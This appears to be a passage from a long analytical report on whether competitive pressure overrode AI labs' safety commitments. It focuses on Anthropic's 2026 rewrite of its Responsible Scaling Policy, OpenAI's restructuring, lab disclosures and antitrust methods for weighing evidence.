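From the start, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, defined several dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one required. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which had to make the model hard to misuse and hard for criminals to steal.

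If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 protections in place at once, it would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was good enough. Anthropic expected that the quicker measures would usually be enough. A higher threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress, required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to withstand theft by governments. Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4.

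A footnote to the pledge contained an escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that total was and press the American government to act. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy had allowed lower requirements only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version. So even before 2026, the pledge depended on what rivals did.

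Anthropic had also loosened the policy in a smaller way in May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections. Version 2.2 no longer required those protections to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic explained that the relevant dangers came mostly from the many people who could use a model, and hardly at all from the few employees who might steal one. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, thought stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Neither reason was about rivals, though a lab without rivals could have taken more time.

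### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February, no longer includes the pledge to keep risk acceptable whatever other developers do. Instead, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist most governments is now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

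The first list still has some substance. Anthropic promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to extend them to more uses if a model could help experts create something far deadlier than COVID-19. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, and to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it doesn't regard as binding. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but didn't weaken any existing safeguard.

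An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. In these promises, "highly capable" means that a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised | Would it delay models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
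| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's safeguards depend on what competitors do under both the old policy and the new one, but GovAI noted that the default has changed from strong safeguards to weaker ones. Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards if others were careless. Now it must strengthen them only if others are careful or it has a clear lead.

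This matters most when nobody knows how careful the others are. In an invented example, Anthropic has four competitors, and each is independently visibly careful with probability 0.5, visibly careless with probability 0.1 and otherwise hard to judge. Under the old rule, the strong safeguards stay unless at least one competitor is visibly careless, so they stay at least about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Under the second promise in the table, Anthropic must have them only if all four are visibly careful, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic could still choose strong safeguards in the other cases, but going without them would no longer break a promise.

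Under both versions of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore could not veto the rewrite, though it had influence through the directors it had chosen.

The trust did gain a power from the rewrite, however. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must now both approve the Risk Report containing this argument. Lowering the safeguards under the old escape clause would have needed the board's approval but only consultation with the trust. In late April, version 3.2 also let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic (2026)). So the trust gained formal powers while the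 promise it might have wanted to protect became weaker.

Later versions did not restore the pledge. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) added a sentence saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, contains the same sentence.

### The case for and against the rewrite

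GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They argued that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks, which they thought was the best option. They considered the loss small because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

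They still objected that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report in which a company admits to high risk while defending a release is unlikely to cause the same alarm. They also objected that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work under the new system, and that it could have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff. And if no company could act alone, they argued, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

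Other critics cared more about the broken promise. TIME, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, reported that Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the pledge as evidence that they would withstand commercial pressure. They withdrew it before it had required them to pause, so their willingness to do so was never tested. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. One reader of his post had expected the company to weaken its commitments and was more upset that Karnofsky seemed to take the lack of regulation as given.

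Karnofsky's main defence is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down drastically or stop, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions so far, but he had felt the pressure himself.

The thresholds were becoming harder to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, which was one of the old thresholds, but added that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Crossing that threshold would not have meant an automatic pause, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the rule just before it would have had to obey it. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security,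 which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. The requirements for the next threshold were harder to meet. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing it, or the similar one for weapons, within two years, and that he saw no way to have the required security by then without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

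### The Pentagon as a rival explanation

The rewrite came out two days before Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, and Enterprise AI World's headline links the change to threats from the Department of Defense. If the Pentagon had forced the change, competition would have little to do with it.

The dates make that unlikely. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change that February, five months before the company won its Pentagon contract. He described what followed as a very long process. Anthropic published its first Roadmap and first Risk Report with the new policy, and a company can't prepare all that in the few days of a crisis.

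The pledge's content also doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic dropped it because of Pentagon pressure. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The pause pledge was about whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for the models it was training. Dropping it gave the Pentagon nothing it is known to have asked for, and Anthropic then refused what the Pentagon did ask for. The dispute might have affected the publication date, but that would explain little about why Anthropic dropped the pledge.

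Government had a slower influence, though. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and the highest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. It had hoped governments would help by the time models were dangerous enough to trigger those requirements. The lack of regulation is a common cause because it affects every American lab. It also makes rivalry matter more, since a law that bound every lab would have removed the fear of falling behind.

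### Whether competition overrode the structure

The first condition for an override is that a constraint existed. Here the constraint could be the pledge, a written rule that Anthropic's managers had to follow until the board changed it, or the governance structure, meaning the board and the trust that helps choose it. Much of the disagreement about this case comes from confusing the two. The pledge clearly lost its force, but the board kept its authority, because changing the pledge required the board's approval.

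It is also debatable whether the constraint had applied to anything yet. No model had triggered a pause, and Anthropic wrote that it had not faced the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful developers carried on. So in February 2026, competition did not make Anthropic release a model that its rules forbade. But a rule can affect decisions before it is enforced, and Anthropic rewrote its rules because it expected them to constrain it.

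The evidence on the third condition, what the board would have wanted without rivals, is unusually good. Outsiders normally have to guess at this, but here the board approved a document that describes it. Under that document, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay its models until it can make a strong argument that they are safe. If every competitor is careful, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. The old pledge required roughly the same actions, but they are now limited to cases where rivals are no threat, as in the last row of the table of reasons for reversals. Bad drafting of the old pledge would not by itself explain that limit. However, the promise was easy to make, since a company can seldom be sure that nobody is about to catch up.

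On the fourth condition, Anthropic itself says its rivals were the reason. In the new policy, it attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the least careful developers set the pace if the careful ones stop. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation hardly flatters a company that had promised to resist such pressure, so Anthropic seems less likely to have chosen it to look good.

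Karnofsky partly disagrees. He sees the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. Some of those flaws, such as thresholds that no test could settle and security goals that took attention away from simpler improvements, had nothing to do with rivals. A lab with no competitors would probably have fixed them too. But he also wrote that slowing down to meet the highest requirements might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. So competition seems to explain why Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, while the design flaws explain much of the rest of the rewrite.

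The remaining question is whether Anthropic's board chose to drop the pledge or was overridden. Under the definition used so far, a board is overridden even when it votes for a change, if it would have voted differently without rivals. Dropping the pledge probably meets that test, and it is the best-documented case among the labs. But if a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world less safe, a fully independent board would also have dropped the pledge. The disagreement is then about whether a lone pause would do any good, which evidence about the company's governance can't settle. Minutes recording what the trustees advised and whether any director wanted to keep the pledge would at least show how independent the decision was.

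### Conditional commitments at other labs

A conditional commitment is a promise that holds only if rivals do something comparable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made such commitments, as has Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

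OpenAI's clause is much like Anthropic's old one: it starts with strong safeguards but lets the company relax them if another developer is careless. Google DeepMind's is closer to Anthropic's new policy. So by early 2026, Anthropic (which has a trust), OpenAI (which is under a foundation) and Google DeepMind (which is part of an ordinary listed company) had all made some of their caution depend on their competitors.

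This is also parallel conduct, and it may have a common cause. When METR first proposed such policies in 2023, it advised labs to include an exit clause that would apply if others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR. The clauses show that the labs expected rivalry to matter. But Google DeepMind has one too, and it has no trust or foundation for competition to override, so having such a clause is not evidence that a lab's structure failed.

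None of this means that a lab has used its exit clause. It would be more informative if one did, because the lab would have to name, or at least describe, the competitor it was responding to. Outsiders could then check whether that competitor had released something dangerous beforehand.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In the second half of 2026, several labs' leaders have asked for restraint they would not undertake alone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google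 DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has already let evaluators in without waiting for others. It seems willing to take the less burdensome steps alone, while it wants the more burdensome ones to apply to everybody.

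We would expect this from a lab that wants to be careful but fears its rivals. An invented example shows why, and also why this isn't proof of those motives. In it, Lab A and Lab B each choose between eight weeks of testing and four. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to Lab A's directors, counting both safety and money.

| Outcome | A wary lab | A tempted lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both test for eight weeks | 10 | 10 |
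| Only Lab A cuts to four | 8 | 12 |
| Both cut to four | 6 | 6 |
| Only Lab B cuts to four | 3 | 3 |

If Lab B cuts its testing, Lab A does best to cut its own, whether it is wary or tempted (6 against 3). Either kind of lab would also welcome a law that held both labs to eight weeks (10 against 6), so both kinds ask for a common rule and neither acts alone. But if Lab B voluntarily stays at eight weeks, a wary Lab A stays too (10 against 8), while a tempted one cuts its testing and takes Lab B's customers (12 against 10). A conditional promise is therefore enough to keep a wary lab at eight weeks, but a tempted lab will stay there only under a law with penalties. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, which would make them tempted labs.

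A lab that cared more about saving four weeks than about the extra safety from longer testing would have no reason to want the rule, unless it expected the rule to hurt its competitors more. The Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. A proposal's contents therefore matter. In October a draft bill of Anthropic's leaked, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than a similar bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have displaced so many state laws.

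The appeals for common rules also came from companies of every legal form. Hassabis and Musk run labs without a trust or foundation, yet they supported the September call, as did Altman and Amodei. In the earlier model, a pressure that makes all labs less careful by the same amount is part of *c*, while an override requires a negative *d*. The appeals are fairly good evidence of a shared pressure. They would be evidence of an override only if the mission-governed labs had been giving up more caution than the others, which the appeals can't show.

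Then, on 30 November, Anthropic acted alone, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the decision from an essay by Amodei. Anthropic's share offering had closed ten days earlier, so it had new shareholders to satisfy. The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training, and a company that stops selling new models can still use them to build better ones. Even so, the pause counts against the idea that competition had left Anthropic unable to hold back by itself. It also came nine months after Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, so the company could still pause without the pledge.

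### What would settle the case

The clearest test would be whether Anthropic returns to its promise once rivals match it. Suppose the auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord find that every lab near the frontier has contained the worst risks. If Anthropic then delayed one of its own models until it was equally safe, as the appendix requires, competition was probably why it had dropped the pledge. If it found a reason not to delay, the design flaws or a change of aims would seem a better explanation. If it restored the full pledge while some competitors were still careless, competition is very unlikely to have been the reason. A law that forced every lab to pause would be much less informative, because Anthropic would have no choice.

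This test may never take place, because the appendix requires strong evidence about all competitors with such models. Those competitors could include Chinese labs that American auditors cannot inspect, and one secretive company would leave the condition unmet.

Some other evidence could arrive sooner. Early drafts of version 3.0 would strengthen Karnofsky's account if the first proposals of 2025 dealt only with unclear thresholds and the argument about rivals appeared later. Anthropic's October roadmap also planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework limits Anthropic's own pace whatever others do, the company will have restored part of the pledge it dropped in February.

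The end of the release pause should be informative too. If Anthropic resumes releases as soon as a competitor overtakes it, before finishing its safety work, that would look much more like an override than the rewrite did, because this time competition would have changed what the company did with a finished model.

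## How far to trust the reasons labs give

When Anthropic ends its release pause, it will presumably explain why, and outsiders will have to decide how much of the explanation to believe. A lab's own account is often the only direct evidence of why it acted.

### Why a lab might blame rivals, or avoid mentioning them

A lab that has done something unpopular has good reason to blame competition. Suppose Lab A cuts its testing from eight weeks to four mainly to save money. If it tells a newspaper that Lab B left it no choice, it sounds like a reluctant participant in a race someone else started. The excuse is hard to disprove because Lab B really is releasing models. It also helps Lab A argue for a law that would bind both labs.

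At other times a lab would rather not mention competition. If Lab A has told customers and recruits that its trust protects testing from commercial pressure, admitting that it set its testing schedule in response to Lab B would imply that the trust had failed. The admission might also attract regulators. So Lab A could credit a better testing method even if rivalry was the real cause. OpenAI may have done this when it credited automation for its shorter tests in 2025, though automation may well have been the true reason.

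How much we learn from a stated reason depends on how much more likely a lab is to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 80% of labs that cut testing because of rivals tell the press so, and 60% of labs that cut it for other reasons also blame rivals. The statement is only about 1.3 times as likely from a lab under pressure, so it is weak evidence. Now suppose Lab A's head of testing writes to the trustees that four weeks is too short and that the lab is cutting testing only because of Lab B. If 30% of labs under pressure produce such a note and 3% of other labs do, the note is ten times as likely from a lab under pressure. Failing to find a note would be much weaker evidence against pressure, because 70% of labs under pressure never write one.

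### Ranking the sources

A reason is more believable if giving a false one would seriously harm the speaker, and if it isn't what the audience wants to hear. This is a rough ranking by those criteria, from least to most believable.

| Source | What a false reason could cost | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Press interview | Some embarrassment | Customers and the public |
| Policy document | Criticism, sometimes a fine | Governments, staff and critics |
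| Securities filing | Lawsuits and penalties | Investors |
| Internal message | Colleagues' trust | People who can often check it |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury | A judge or jury, with opposing lawyers present |

In a press interview, Jared Kaplan explained Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". He was defending an unpopular choice, so his remark alone is weak evidence of why Anthropic made it.

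A policy document is a little better, because readers can hold the company to it later. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* commits the company to pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably do the same. Since January, a Californian law, SB 53, has also let the state fine large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law covers statements about the risks and how a company manages them, not about its motives.

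Motives are hard to verify from any source in the table. A court can establish how many weeks a lab tested a model, but it can seldom prove that a manager didn't have the reason they gave. The threat of punishment therefore does less to keep people honest about their reasons than about what happened.

Internal messages rank above securities filings, even though a false message carries less legal risk, partly because colleagues often know enough to notice a false reason and may need the real one to do their jobs. But people also write to colleagues in haste. In March 2026 someone leaked a memo in which Dario Amodei called Sam Altman's public statements about the Pentagon dispute "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei apologised for the memo's tone, saying he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered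 views". That may be true, but he also had an obvious reason to disown the memo.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk warnings take up 69,800 words, about 30%, of Anthropic's October prospectus (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The law encourages this, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over an important falsehood or omission in a company's registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but hardly ever for including too many, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of and write that it "could" happen.

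The result is legally careful but often generic. The Securities and Exchange Commission discourages warnings that would apply to any company, but many still appear in filings. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning that any safety incident could significantly damage its business. An airline or a baby food maker could give the same warning. The Commission also doesn't vouch for what companies file, and Anthropic printed the standard notice to that effect on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

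Some warnings are specific enough to be useful. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the unusual admission that people inside Anthropic worry about existential risk. Statements about the past are also worth more than statements about what might happen. A company that writes "could" about something that has already happened may be misleading investors, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on those grounds over a privacy flaw in Google+. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded its safeguards had already failed in some cases. Anthropic also wrote, in a passage Lansing quotes, that regulators had used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors. If so, being open about safety had already put it at a disadvantage.

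Mowshowitz found stronger claims about competition in the filing. Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. It also still held that most of its plan for slowing AI down should apply to the whole industry.

Both claims fit competitive pressure, but they would also reassure investors that the company means to keep up with its rivals and won't sacrifice their money unless those rivals do the same. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The release pause after the offering gives him some support. It doesn't strictly contradict the filing, but few investors who had read it would have expected the pause.

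Anthropic also acknowledged that the regulation it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. This is weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, because the rules it wants would bind those competitors too, and nearly any company that lobbies for regulation would have to include such a warning.

The amendments are more revealing, because readers can see what changed. Anthropic described its structure on the October cover as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, and it used the same words three weeks later. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company added a warning that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In another amendment eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models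 and its overall rate of progress. These statements are specific and dated, and they made extra safety requirements more likely just as the company was trying to sell shares. They are good evidence that Anthropic really expected AI to speed up its research, but they don't show whether it would have wanted that speedup less without rivals.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This spending was nearly 30% of the quarter's revenue, and it helped turn a profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million. By paying so much extra, Anthropic clearly wanted chips without delay. It might have feared losing customers to OpenAI, or it might have had more customers than it could serve.

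Going public may make Anthropic's later statements harder to interpret. The State of AI, a website, argues that talk of existential risk used to do the company little harm, because it marked Anthropic out as the lab that cared about safety. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic now warns investors that others may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. Its executives therefore have more reason to be vague, so a frank remark from one of them should be more credible than before.

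### Why OpenAI changed its structure

The lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* made public a founder's private notes from when the founders were deciding on their lab's legal form. Outsiders rarely see such notes. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, sued in 2024, arguing that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose.

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published shortly before the trial, gives much the same reason. In this account, Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure, but the talks failed because Musk wanted full control, and the others then found their own way to raise the money.

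Co-founder Greg Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017 partly support this. They record Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, asking how a nonprofit could ever raise billions. But Brockman also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money wouldn't speed it up just then. The founders were planning for costs they expected later.

The notes also contain motives less prominent in the public account. Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and worried that Musk would start a competing lab. Altman told Brockman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever that he mainly wanted them to be motivated, and that they should work out a for-profit if they would be unhappy in a nonprofit. Brockman also had his own finances in mind. At the trial, jurors heard a journal entry in which he asked himself, "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026, *'What Will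 Take Me To $1B?'*). OpenAI did not include that entry in its January post.

The clearest comparison with a rival lab came from Musk, who told the others in January 2018 that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". He had been urging them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, so he had a reason to make OpenAI's position sound hopeless.

Both sides chose extracts that suited their case. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a social purpose. OpenAI then published more of the notes, in which Brockman also wrote that they would rather stay a nonprofit than join Tesla. OpenAI's longer version still has an ellipsis where text is missing.

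Testimony ranks highest in the table, but it isn't always more reliable than an old diary. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Atkins, only days before the diary entry about $1 billion, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Both accounts can be true if he was describing a plan and not making a promise. But he testified more than eight years later, in defense of a company he helps run, whereas he had little reason to write anything misleading in his own diary. Testimony is most useful when it hurts the witness, as when Altman acknowledged under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

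On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors never got past the first question on their form (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*), so the verdict isn't evidence of why OpenAI changed its structure.

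The notes make it hard to call that change a competitive override. Rivalry was one of several worries, and the people running the nonprofit already preferred a for-profit. Musk asked the others to commit to the nonprofit, but he also wanted more board seats and had earlier been willing to turn it into a company.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for its second restructuring, completed in 2025. Its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Bloomberg had earlier described OpenAI's October funding round as oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can attract too much money even if some investors refuse. But OpenAI was writing to an official who could oppose its plans, so it had a strong reason to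 stress the old structure's drawbacks. After OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view. He was probably trying to reassure SoftBank's own shareholders, but his remark suggests that at least one very large investor could accept nonprofit control.

### The Gulf investment memo

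In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and Kurko (2025) reported on it in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich dictators. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

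Anthropic's CEO wrote that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without investment from the Middle East, which he estimated had $100 billion or more to invest, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He also wrote that he wished the company weren't in this position (American Bazaar).

Amodei's message is better evidence of pressure than most public statements because it contains admissions that would look bad if it leaked. He named the pressure, acknowledged the moral downside, and described a principle he was giving up. The pressure he described came from both rivalry and the need for capital, because Anthropic needed that much money only to stay at the frontier.

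Still, many of his readers had joined Anthropic because of its values, and he had to persuade them to accept something they would dislike. He might naturally tell them "we have no choice" whether or not it was true. The message also gives only the chief executive's reasons. It doesn't show what the trust's directors would have decided without rivals, so it can't establish an override by itself.

### Checking a stated reason against conduct

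A reason deserves more trust if someone recorded it before the decision. Brockman wrote his notes 16 months before OpenAI created its for-profit arm, and Amodei sent his message before Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. Neither reason could have been an excuse invented afterwards. OpenAI's lawyers, by contrast, wrote to the attorney general after the company had announced that it wanted to restructure. Even an early record isn't proof, because a manager who expects a decision to be unpopular may prepare the excuse in advance.

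A true reason should also predict other choices. If OpenAI's founders had wanted a for-profit mainly to get rid of Musk, they should have lost interest in one once he left. They created one 13 months later, and OpenAI has since raised far more than donors were likely to give. This supports money as the reason, but it doesn't distinguish the company's need for money from the founders' wish for it.

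Anthropic's record on regulation is a similar test. If the company won't slow down alone because of its rivals, it should support laws that bind them too. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. However, after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This mixed record is consistent with either a sincere wish for common rules or a preference for mild ones.

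The hardest test of a lab's stated reason is whether the lab sticks to it when doing so hurts the lab. American Bazaar reports that Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money. Anthropic gave up nothing by ruling out that buyer, because the shares on sale in 2024 belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the proceeds were going to FTX's creditors. A year later the same principle would have cost Anthropic capital it wanted, and Amodei set the principle aside. He kept his objections to the Pentagon's terms even after Anthropic was blacklisted, which makes them much more credible as the real reason for that refusal.

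We can now test the reason Amodei gave for taking Gulf money in the same way, because Anthropic has far more cash than it had in 2025. If he set aside his objections because the company needed capital, it should now be more willing to turn such investors away. But its commitments for computing power would give it a plausible reason to keep accepting their money.

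## Weighing the clues together with only a few labs

A single clue, such as a date, a broken promise or a chief executive's explanation, seldom settles why a lab acted as it did. Outsiders usually have several clues and need a way to combine them. American judges have faced this problem for decades in price-fixing cases, where companies raise prices together but there is no direct evidence that they agreed to.

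### What courts require beyond parallel conduct

American law bans agreements that restrain trade, but not similar behaviour alone. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) uses a market with two sellers to show why agreement and similar behaviour are hard to tell apart. Each seller can make the product for $10, and together they would earn the most by charging $25. They announce their prices publicly and never speak to each other. If one drops to $24.50, it wins every customer for a while, and then the other retaliates by charging $10 for a long time. Eventually both learn to stay at $25. Customers pay what a cartel would have charged them, but a court can hardly order a company to ignore its rival's prices.

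This is why the Supreme Court wanted more than parallel behaviour in *Twombly*, the telephone case. Lawyers call the extra evidence "plus factors". These include acts that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, regular opportunities to talk, unusually high profits and the lack of a believable business reason. Courts have recognised dozens of them, but Kovacic and colleagues complained that judges rarely say which ones matter most.

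They proposed grading each plus factor by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the factor is if the companies colluded than if they didn't. In one of their illustrations, 15% of cartels tell their sales staff to put "price before volume", while only 0.1% of competing companies do, which gives a ratio of 150. In another, two thirds of cartels have stable market shares, but so do a fifth of competitive markets, which gives a ratio of 3.3. If the initial chance of a cartel was 25%, the sales instruction raises it to 98%, while stable shares raise it to 53%. So a clue can be strong even if most cartels never show it, as long as competing companies hardly ever do.

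The table shows how many clues would take a court from even odds to more than 90% certainty, if the clues are independent.

| Likelihood ratio of each clue | Clues needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |

A clue's strength also depends on the industry. Machines that make linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, run day and night at a single speed, so each company's share of production hardly changes whether or not there is a cartel. Stable shares are much stronger evidence of a cartel among vitamin makers, whose production varies. For the same reason, two AI models launched in the same week are weak evidence of anything when some rival launches one nearly every week.

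### Three legal battles over memory chips

DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make roughly 90% of it. The industry's first big price-fixing case ended with guilty pleas, prison terms for executives and about $730 million in fines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*.

In the second, buyers accused the three companies of jointly holding back supply from 2016 to 2018. Samsung had moved first, and the other two followed about a month later. That gave them time to see what Samsung was doing and decide that following would be profitable, so they could have followed without an agreement. The buyers lost, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022).

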